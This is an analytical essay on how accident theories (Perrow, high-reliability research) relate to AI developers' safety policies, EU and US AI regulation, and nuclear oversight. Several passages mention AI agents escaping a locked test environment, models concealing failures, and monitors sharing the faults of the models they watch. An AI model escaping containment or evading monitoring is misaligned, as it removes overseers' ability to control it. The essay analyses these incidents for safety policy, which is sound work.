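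Their case could therefore hold even if the Berkeley research were wrong. If hospitals, banks and software companies can defend themselves well enough, an AI developer does not need to run as safely as an aircraft carrier. Nor would evidence that high-reliability habits work show that society can withstand an attack by someone using a well-run company's model.

### Accidents that are both inevitable and avoidable

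Some papers use both theories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) was written for a general audience at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. It cites Perrow for the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. It then says that organisations with a strong safety culture "can successfully avoid catastrophes", but that high-reliability practices are "not a panacea".

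These statements are consistent if accidents differ from catastrophes, and Hendrycks and colleagues do distinguish the two. They want organisations to concentrate on stopping accidents from cascading into catastrophes. Their opening examples, *Challenger* and Chernobyl, fit less well. They use them to show that disasters happen even without outside pressure, but Perrow thought better management could have prevented both.

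Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence that some organisations avoid catastrophe comes from La Porte and Consolini's 1991 paper and Dietterich's short summary of other people's studies. According to the 1991 paper, these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. AI developers do not meet this condition for success by Hendrycks and colleagues' own account, since they say that the inner workings of AI remain a mystery even to those who create it. They partly admit this problem when they say that AI companies will have to go beyond the best existing high-reliability practices.

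Hendrycks and colleagues also draw their recommendations from both normal accident theory and high-reliability research. They recommend loose coupling, which was Perrow's remedy, as well as redundancy and several layers of defence, which he distrusted. An AI company could do both, for example by having separate teams test a model by different methods. But if it adds automated monitors that can each change how the model runs, it gains a layer of protection and also makes the system more complex. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how to weigh the added protection against the added complexity.

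They are more convincing on why formal arrangements may fail. They recommend that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer, but they also tell a fictional story in which the company's culture makes the post ineffective. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives reply that the company's procedures work well enough and that competitors have done much less, and the outnumbered officer reluctantly approves the plan. After a second warning fails, the officer resigns and cannot publicly explain why because of a non-disparagement agreement.

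Brundage and colleagues combine the theories in an appendix on lessons from other industries. They describe safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact, citing *Normal Accidents* among other sources. They then report a belief among safety engineers that catastrophic accidents are "often anticipatable and avoidable" if people pay enough attention to process and learn from near misses.

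Perrow denied this for system accidents, in which failures combine in ways nobody foresees. He would have agreed about most other disasters, and the word "often" is consistent with both views. But someone who read only this appendix would probably not guess that the book it cites argues for abandoning nuclear power.

Their example is Chernobyl. They report that the International Atomic Energy Agency found flaws in the reactor design and "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules". Perrow also considered Chernobyl avoidable, so it is not evidence that system accidents are avoidable. The emphasis on broken rules is also closer to the agency's first account of the disaster than to its 1992 revision.

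The appendix also describes a ladder of safety cultures. It runs from the "pathological" organisation, where people deny problems and blame one another, through "reactive", "bureaucratic" and "proactive" stages to a "generative" or high-reliability culture. Brundage and colleagues attribute the ladder to safety engineering research, but they cite a web page by Cairn Risk Consulting. The ladder may have better support elsewhere, but that page alone is a weak basis for telling auditors what to look for. The appendix also gives no evidence that organisations higher up the ladder have fewer accidents.

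This matters because they want auditors to judge whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed" and that its elements do not reduce risk by predictable amounts. An auditor could accept this and still learn a lot from asking staff what happened the last time they reported a problem. It would be harder to justify grading the company and treating the grade as a measure of risk.

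### Reconciling the theories through time

Williams and Yampolskiy try to show that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory describe different periods in the life of the same organisation. They take the idea from Shrivastava and colleagues, who thought that both sides had neglected time.

The explanation starts with the Swiss cheese model of safety. The holes in each slice move and change shape, so they will eventually line up, however many slices there are. But this may take much longer than anyone plans to run the system, in which case, Shrivastava and colleagues say, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

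Reliable organisations decline because a good safety record makes people complacent, and they find quicker ways to do their work. Local practice slowly departs from the written procedures, a process the organisational researcher Scott Snook called practical drift. Each unit gets used to working in its own way, which causes little trouble while the units do not depend closely on one another. But when an emergency or an unusual mission forces them to act together quickly, they no longer know what to expect from one another, the situation becomes too complex to manage, and an accident follows.

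On this account, high-reliability research explains how organisations resist drift and contain incidents while their habits are strong. Normal accident theory explains what happens when an organisation that has drifted far suddenly has to work as a tightly coupled system again.

The point about time is sound for a single system but weaker for many. If a plant has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year, its chance of at least one over forty years is about 0.4%, and its owner could reasonably call the accident immaterial. Across 400 such plants over the same period, the chance of at least one accident is about 80%. Thousands of organisations may use the same AI model at once, and their failures may not be independent, because every copy has the same flaws. A regulator may therefore face a serious risk even if the risk for each user is negligible.

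The account of drift departs from Perrow's theory more than it appears to. Perrow argued that system accidents happen even where everyone tries hard to be safe, whereas in this account the accident happens only after good habits have decayed. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that defenders of high-reliability research would say the organisation had by then stopped being highly reliable. Defenders could say this after any accident, so unless the decay can be measured in advance, no accident could count against their theory.

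Coupling also means different things in the two theories. For Perrow it was mainly a property of the technology. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry within minutes whether or not the staff followed the manual. In the drift account, coupling falls when people stop following shared procedures and rises again when they have to coordinate. Williams and Yampolskiy blur the distinction further by saying decentralisation reduces coupling and increases complexity, whereas Perrow did not think managers could loosen a reactor's coupling by handing decisions to the operators.

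Drift may still be a useful idea for AI companies, but they work on a shorter schedule than a power plant or an army unit. The next model arrives a few months after the last, so a routine for testing one model has little time to decay, but also little time to become a habit.

### Whether small accidents can stay small

The most promising way to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability research is to accept that small accidents are inevitable but hold that well-run organisations can prevent catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. Perrow would have accepted part of it, since he also thought that few accidents become catastrophes.

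To explain why some accidents stay small, Perrow pointed to conditions such as the wind, whereas the reconciliation credits the organisation with noticing and containing them. But a large accident can begin the same way as a small one, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not understand theirs until much of the damage was done. If containment depends on people working out what is going on, it depends on an ability Perrow thought they would lack.

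Containment is more dependable when it works without anyone having to understand the accident. At Three Mile Island, the building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material inside. Perrow objects that extra safety devices add new interactions to a system, but this applies only weakly to a thick concrete shell, which can interact with the rest of the plant in few ways. In his terms, small accidents can stay small when the last barrier is simple and largely separate from the system that fails.

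Some accidents in AI development have done little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers, while tidying their code, accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. Training then encouraged what it should have discouraged, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Nobody halted it during the night, and the harm was small only because the model was still in training and had limited abilities.

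The barrier does not always hold, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped their locked test environment. That escape was not a catastrophe, but a software barrier can share weaknesses with the systems around it, and a capable agent may look for them. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that anyone who obtains a model can copy it, and the developer cannot then recall it. Developers can still limit the harm before that happens, for example through staged release, where a company gives a model to more people gradually and fixes the failures it finds along the way. This works for failures that show up while the model has few users, but it helps less with those that appear only at full scale or that the model conceals.

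Effective containment makes catastrophes rarer but does not eliminate them. Suppose an industry has twenty serious accidents a year and one in a thousand becomes a catastrophe. It can expect a catastrophe about once in fifty years. If better habits make that escalation ten times rarer, the interval grows to about five hundred years. An improvement that large would settle the argument in many industries, but it might not have satisfied Perrow, who wanted to abandon nuclear power even though he expected its catastrophes to be rare.

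A good record is also limited evidence of safety. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the chance of failure per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The *Enterprise*'s 250,000 landings without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 1 in 83,000 per landing. That risk is acceptable on a carrier, where the worst result is the loss of an aircraft and its crew. It would be far too high for an AI failure that could kill millions, and a developer would need a much longer record to rule it out. The developer would also have to show that one model's record is evidence about the next model's risk.

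## What AI companies' own frameworks take from safety research

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken practices from older hazardous industries, including layered safeguards and structured arguments that a system is safe. Anthropic's policy does not mention the research on why organisations have accidents, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in public mainly by pointing to regulated industries.

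### Anthropic's borrowed practices

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described what it had learned from using the policy. It was looking for ideas in nuclear security, biosecurity, systems safety, autonomous vehicles, aerospace and cybersecurity, and it granted that none of these fields alone would be "perfectly analogous". It did not say where the analogies fail or name any theory of accidents.

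Several of the practices would still have been familiar to Perrow or the Berkeley group. Anthropic decided in advance which test results would count as an intolerable risk, because clear commitments help stop "production pressures" from weakening its standards. It set up a team to attack its own evaluations and safeguards, and called this a "second line of defense", a phrase from corporate risk management. After the company tested Claude 3 Opus, the team commented on whether the tests might have missed some of the model's capabilities, and the board received those comments. Staff could also report concerns about the policy anonymously.

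Anthropic also concluded that the complexity of this work "requires a high level of central coordination". Perrow thought interactive complexity called for local discretion. Both could be right, since Anthropic meant the complexity of its own programme of work. But someone who had read Perrow would at least have asked whether the people closest to a model were free to act on what they saw.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. Neither version mentions Perrow, high-reliability organisations, safety culture, near misses or defence in depth, but some of the commitments resemble high-reliability practices. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to investigate anonymous reports, protect the people who make them and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements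 to stop staff raising safety concerns. Under that promise, the risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story, who resigned and could not say why, would have been free to explain the resignation.

The reporting process is narrower than the one high-reliability researchers describe. Anthropic's staff report possible breaches of the policy, whereas staff in a high-reliability organisation report every error and near miss, whether or not anyone broke a rule. An engineer who sees a model behave oddly in a test that followed every procedure has no breach to report. Anthropic plans to fill part of this gap with automated monitoring. As it prepares for models that can automate AI research, it wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could give the company a detailed, current picture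 of its operations, provided that the AI searching the logs does not have the same faults as the AI it monitors.

Anthropic also keeps the decision to stop near the top. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt flights, but the policy gives ordinary staff no comparable power. The company can delay a model's release until a meeting is held, but agents already working inside the company may do harm before then.

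### How Anthropic's commitments have loosened

In October 2024, five months after explaining how pre-set tests helped against production pressure, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a dangerous level of capability. Its reasons were sensible: fixed tests can miss new risks, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Before the *Challenger* launch, by Vaughan's account, that burden fell on the engineers with doubts, who could not produce the proof their organisation expected. However, people under pressure can adjust an argument more easily than a score they have already published.

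That same month Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the required sixfold buffer, a safety margin between its current models and the danger threshold. The company judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet predict the right size with confidence.

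The sequence resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but that does not show that Anthropic was wrong. A three-day delay is less serious than a scorched seal, the company published the lapses itself, and it had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. However, NASA's engineers also had good reasons at each step. An AI company should therefore review its revisions as a series and check whether most of them move in the same direction, because each may look reasonable on its own.

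The biggest revision was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. Under the first policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

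Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar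 ones.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Anthropic is disputing the last premise in the argument for restraint, that stopping must reduce accidents overall. Its reasoning doesn't depend on whether accidents are inevitable, so a company could accept all of normal accident theory and still reason this way. Perrow wanted society to give up nuclear power, which is different from asking one utility to close its plants while the others keep theirs running.

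Competition also affects how Anthropic weighs its own risks. In its regular Risk Reports, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers, which is fairly close to Perrow's policy test. But it may rely partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year, the combined chance is about 4.9%. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing would remove only about one percentage point, so all five may decide to continue. To limit its use of this argument, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and it requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

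### Layered safeguards and safety cases

Both companies use the term "defence in depth". Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, matched Reason's Swiss cheese model, though Anthropic did not name him. They had four layers against misuse: access controls for different groups of users, AI filters that screen prompts and answers as they appear, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to attacks that get through.

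How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If an attack that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other three, one in 80 gets past all four. Anthropic's plans gave the example of a small Claude model that scans for anything suspicious and passes it to a larger Claude model. Two models from the same family could well miss the same attacks.

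Perrow's objection that safeguards interact with the rest of the system is weaker here. He was writing about accidents, while these layers are aimed at deliberate misuse, and a filter that wrongly blocks an answer rarely endangers anyone. The objection is more serious for OpenAI, which applies the term "defense in depth" more widely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, has the main heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". OpenAI contains models in closed environments during research, monitors the ones its own staff use, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. Some of these safeguards therefore have to hold against the model itself, which might find a way round one that also weakens another.

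OpenAI makes firmer promises in its *Preparedness Framework*. It does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but top leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject the advice. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in California and the European Union.

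OpenAI borrows most explicitly from safety research in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. A safety case, used in several hazardous industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a particular system. Anthropic had drawn on the same method for its 2024 revision. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult "due to the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

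This limit on transfer is more specific than Anthropic's, and it closely resembles Perrow's argument. If a system is interactively complex, analysts cannot list all the important failures in advance, and a safety case depends on that list. OpenAI responds by trying to write better safety cases, whereas Perrow would have asked whether anyone should run the system before it has a good one. Their positions are closer than they look, because a rule against continuing training without adequate documents also restrains developers, if someone enforces it.

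OpenAI has also held back in practice, pausing its frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to the escape of the company's agents from their test environment and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. An accident and a threshold set in advance seem to have been enough to slow the company down, without any theory of accidents.

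### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model AI regulation on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would assess the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly.

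The theories he discusses alongside this proposal are about regulation. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek for the point that regulators often lack the information they need. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Both ideas help explain why Anthropic used to ask only for transparency.

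Aviation shows how much strict regulation can achieve, but a similar agency that tests AI models before release might never have seen the model that escaped at OpenAI, because it was unreleased. Amodei would also allow authorised private organisations to do the testing, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of such delegation. Amodei's testers would be outsiders, unlike Boeing's own staff, but they could face similar pressure if AI companies were their only source of income. Anthropic's own policy guards against this by excluding reviewers who depend entirely on work from AI companies.

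Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and may then need harsher rules. Perrow made a similar distinction between airliners and nuclear power. The change is hard to recognise in time, and Amodei prefers to write rules for dangers that are already emerging.

By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats the escape at OpenAI much as a high-reliability organisation would treat a near miss. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He wants every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and says that Anthropic has had similar, milder ones. He also proposes embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access like employees and check the training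 process as well as finished models. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators would help to close the gap in the aviation model because they could see a model long before its release.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question that divides Perrow from the Berkeley group. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He therefore considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

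Perrow also accepted that good management could lower the odds of an accident, but he thought that in some systems it could not lower them far enough. Amodei is betting that AI is not one of those systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as the view that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

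Amodei says that Anthropic's track record supports its strategy. His examples are of the company giving up revenue and commercial lead, which may be good evidence of its intentions but is not evidence that it can prevent accidents. The high-reliability studies would be more relevant to accident prevention, if their findings hold for AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Embedded evaluators and a regulator with the power to block releases would answer part of that objection, provided the companies do not choose how strict the evaluators and regulator are.

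### Whether a company needs the theory

An operating policy may work better without accident theory. Staff need to know who can approve a release and where to raise concerns, and a pilot's checklist works without citations to the research behind it. Researchers still dispute both normal accident theory and high-reliability studies, so a company that based its rules on either could give its staff false confidence.

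A less generous reading is that companies adopt the parts of safety research that let them keep deploying their systems. Layered safeguards, stress-testing teams and reporting channels all help manage deployment, but a company can have all of them without asking whether it should abandon or simplify a system. Some critics go further and accuse companies of using safety language to weaken standards.

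The companies' conduct does not fit this reading very well. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI did pause in 2026. Anthropic later narrowed its promise because of competition, which citing Perrow would not have removed. For an operating policy, leaving out the practices this research recommends matters more than leaving out the researchers' names. A developer could give engineers the authority to halt an agent immediately, collect reports of near misses that broke no rule, and check whether each new safeguard interferes with the old ones. These measures would all take resources, but a developer could adopt them without settling whether Perrow was right.

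Theory matters more when a company's leader is advising legislators. Amodei asks them to accept that good choices can make the risk very small, and to slow AI development without stopping it. Perrow and the Berkeley group disagreed about whether good management can keep the risk very small for a complex, fast-moving technology, and legislators need to know that the question is still open.

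## What regulators and official guidance ask for under the name of culture

Anthropic's scaling policy does not mention safety culture, but Anthropic has signed a European code that calls for something similar. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The independent experts who drafted the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter.

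In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to make sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The drafters gave seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
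2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
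6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign get a "presumption of conformity". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this means regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the Act. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

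A company could comply with Measure 8.3 without meeting all seven indicators, because they are only examples, joined by "and/or". The drafters set no minimum survey score. They defined "near miss" in the glossary but not "risk culture", and they cited no evidence that companies that meet the indicators have fewer accidents.

To show that it complies, a company must keep track of its processes, measures and key decisions and describe them to the EU's AI Office on request. A template for company frameworks by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section headed "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". The public may see very little of this, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit.

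### How an encouragement became a commitment

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) only encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its drafters said they had added the idea, along with internal audit, in response to stakeholder suggestions. The draft mentioned tone from the top, "effective communication and challenge", and incentives against excessive risk-taking, including rewards for caution and for flagging risks internally.

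That draft also contained possible performance indicators, some with numerical targets, such as larger companies spending 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The indicators for internal responsibility included a chief risk officer and a risk or audit committee, but the drafters proposed no indicators for culture. They removed all the indicators in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version.

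The final text turned the encouragement into a commitment. It also added indicators that leave records, such as surveys and the use of reporting channels, but dropped the explicit rewards for caution. Whistleblower protection, which had been a separate commitment in the second draft, became two of the seven examples of a healthy culture. The drafters still thought the law left whistleblowers exposed. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

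### A term from bank supervision

The drafters did not explain where they got the phrase "risk culture", but their wording suggests it came from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote guidance to help supervisors assess the risk culture of banks. The consultation draft of this guidance, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), listed four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge and incentives.

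Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) shows that the board's third indicator became "effective communication and challenge" in the final guidance. The second EU draft used the same phrase. It listed three of the board's four indicators in the same order, and the rest of that commitment dealt with the remaining one, accountability. The EU drafters also cited the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model, which separates the people who take risks from those who oversee them and those who audit the oversight.

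Accident research had at most an indirect influence. The Financial Stability Board suggested that directors with experience in healthcare or nuclear energy could give banks useful advice on culture, but its guidance came mostly from supervisors and financial firms.

The origin matters because culture serves a different purpose in each industry. The nuclear definition of 1991 makes safety an overriding priority. A bank makes money by taking risks, so its supervisors ask whether it keeps to its risk appetite, the amount of risk its board has chosen to accept. In principle, a bank could take very large risks and still have a sound risk culture. In *Feedback on the FSB's Consultative Document*, Ashby, Power and Palermo asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to describe such a bank, to make clear whether regulators objected to its culture or to the amount of risk it took.

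The phrase "reasoned and balanced" follows the banking idea. AI companies that sign the code also decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, so a company could meet all seven indicators while its staff followed a framework that accepted too much risk. When a bank's bet fails, its shareholders bear at least part of the loss, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no stake in the company.

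The evidence that failures in risk culture caused the financial crisis is also weaker than the official language suggests. In November 2013, the Financial Stability Board wrote that such failures "are often considered a root cause" of the crisis. Five months later, when it announced the final guidance, the Board wrote that weaknesses in risk culture "were a root cause" (Financial Stability Board, 2014). The announcement cited no study for the stronger claim.

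Ashby and colleagues had given the board reasons for caution about "tone from the top" during the consultation. They had held more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops over 18 months, mostly at British banks and insurers. They found that the phrase had become "a kind of mantra", although few participants had raised it. They also pointed out that the idea conflicts with the less hierarchical view of culture held by Weick and Sutcliffe, who brought the five high-reliability principles to a wide readership. An organisation that defers to the people with the most expertise should not depend so heavily on its leaders' tone.

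Their other warnings apply equally well to AI companies. Staff surveys measure behaviour only indirectly, and a firm can look worse than another just because it documents its work less well. They still thought supervisors should take an interest in culture, but they didn't think anyone yet knew what a soundly managed culture looked like.

### American guidance and the international report

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. One of the outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is that organisations have policies and practices to foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset".

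The playbook that NIST provides with the framework does not cite any accident research for the "safety first" provision. Its references include the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models, similar guidance from the Canadian bank supervisor, a book on responsible machine learning, a management article about whether companies live up to their stated values, and an AI ethics maturity model from the software company Salesforce. NIST recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question a design and have enough authority to change it. It also suggests that organisations ask whether operators have a documented way to report incidents and near misses, which is the closest this provision comes to high-reliability practice.

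*SB 53*, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). It does not require companies to promote a good culture. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers have 15 days to report an incident, and only 24 hours in some cases. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which could alert the state to dangers from models that the public has never used.

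The law bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that this protection covers only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other staff must rely on existing law, which protects anyone who reports a legal violation. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something dangerous but legal is therefore less well protected.

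The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science for governments and imposes no duties. Bengio had also chaired the EU code's working group on technical safeguards. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the report divides companies' risk management into identifying risks, analysing them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. The paper also lists four layers of safeguards: changes to training, controls at deployment, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society.

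This scheme resembles defence in depth, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise its last layer. Both contributed to the report, as did Dietterich, who wanted AI used in high-risk settings only where the organisation around it could be highly reliable. Culture would fit most naturally under governance, but the first three layers can work to some extent whatever a company's culture. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon still works if the staff who maintain it are afraid of their managers, although they may be slow to report that it has stopped working.

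### An argument from *Challenger*

Unlike the EU code and NIST's framework, *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, is built around an argument from past accidents. Its author worked in the space industry for fifteen years and now develops standards for managing AI risks, and writes in a personal capacity, not for the OECD. The essay attributes the loss of *Challenger* to schedule pressure, a poor understanding of the booster seals and a poor safety culture, and argues that AI development has all three problems.

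The essay's best evidence is about overconfidence. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. That rate was higher than its engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and far higher than its managers had believed.

However, one accident is not enough to show that culture was the cause. Many organisations have tight schedules and overconfident managers without suffering a disaster, and few people study them. Vaughan examined the same launch and concluded that people had largely followed the rules. The essay also attributes the finding about safety culture to the presidential commission on *Challenger*, but the commission described a flawed decision-making process. Its report came out in June 1986, before the Chernobyl inquiry brought the phrase "safety culture" into use.

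The essay cites the strong record of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as its positive example. SUBSAFE also checks that hulls are sound, so its record cannot separate the effect of attitudes from that of inspections. The essay attributes the 1968 loss of the submarine *Scorpion* to its lack of SUBSAFE certification, although the cause remains disputed.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA treated flights that had survived seal damage as evidence of safety, even though the damage meant that the seals were not working as designed. The most useful lesson from this case does not depend on a company's culture. A regulator could require AI companies to explain each serious surprise in a model's behaviour before they release the model.

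### How a nuclear regulator judges culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has gone much further than AI regulators in trying to inspect culture. In a 2011 policy statement, it defined safety culture as the values and behaviours that result from a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It listed nine traits, including leaders' commitment to safety and an environment in which people can raise concerns without fear. The statement is not binding, but the NRC has applied the same ideas in its inspections.

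Before the NRC revised its inspections in 2026, the system worked roughly as follows. An inspector found a failing, such as a skipped step in a procedure, and the NRC judged how much it mattered for safety. The inspector then looked for the main cause and, where possible, matched it to one of a list of habits linked to safety culture. If the same habit kept appearing at a plant, the NRC told the operator to deal with it and could ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture. At plants in serious trouble, the NRC did its own assessment, using interviews and focus groups.

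The NRC gave culture more weight after a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The company's own investigation found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required.

The NRC starts with an observed failure and works back to the culture behind it, while most of the EU code's indicators cover what a company tells its staff and how they respond. The NRC's method is harder to satisfy with documents, but it requires frequent inspections, and the NRC bases inspectors at the plants. The EU code does not place inspectors inside AI companies, though the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do similar work.

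Such a system is also vulnerable to cuts. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commission voted in March 2026 for a leaner process. Together with earlier changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, this reduces routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justifies the reduction partly by the industry's improved performance. Its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* also address its programme for these recurring causes. If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a bad habit that used to produce five findings a year would produce about three, and the plant would look better even if nothing there had changed.

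### What an inspector could check

An inspector at an AI company could quickly confirm that it had published a whistleblower policy and sent staff the annual notice, but this would prove little about its culture. On tone from the top, the inspector could likewise confirm that the chief executive had explained the framework to staff, but not that anyone had acted differently as a result.

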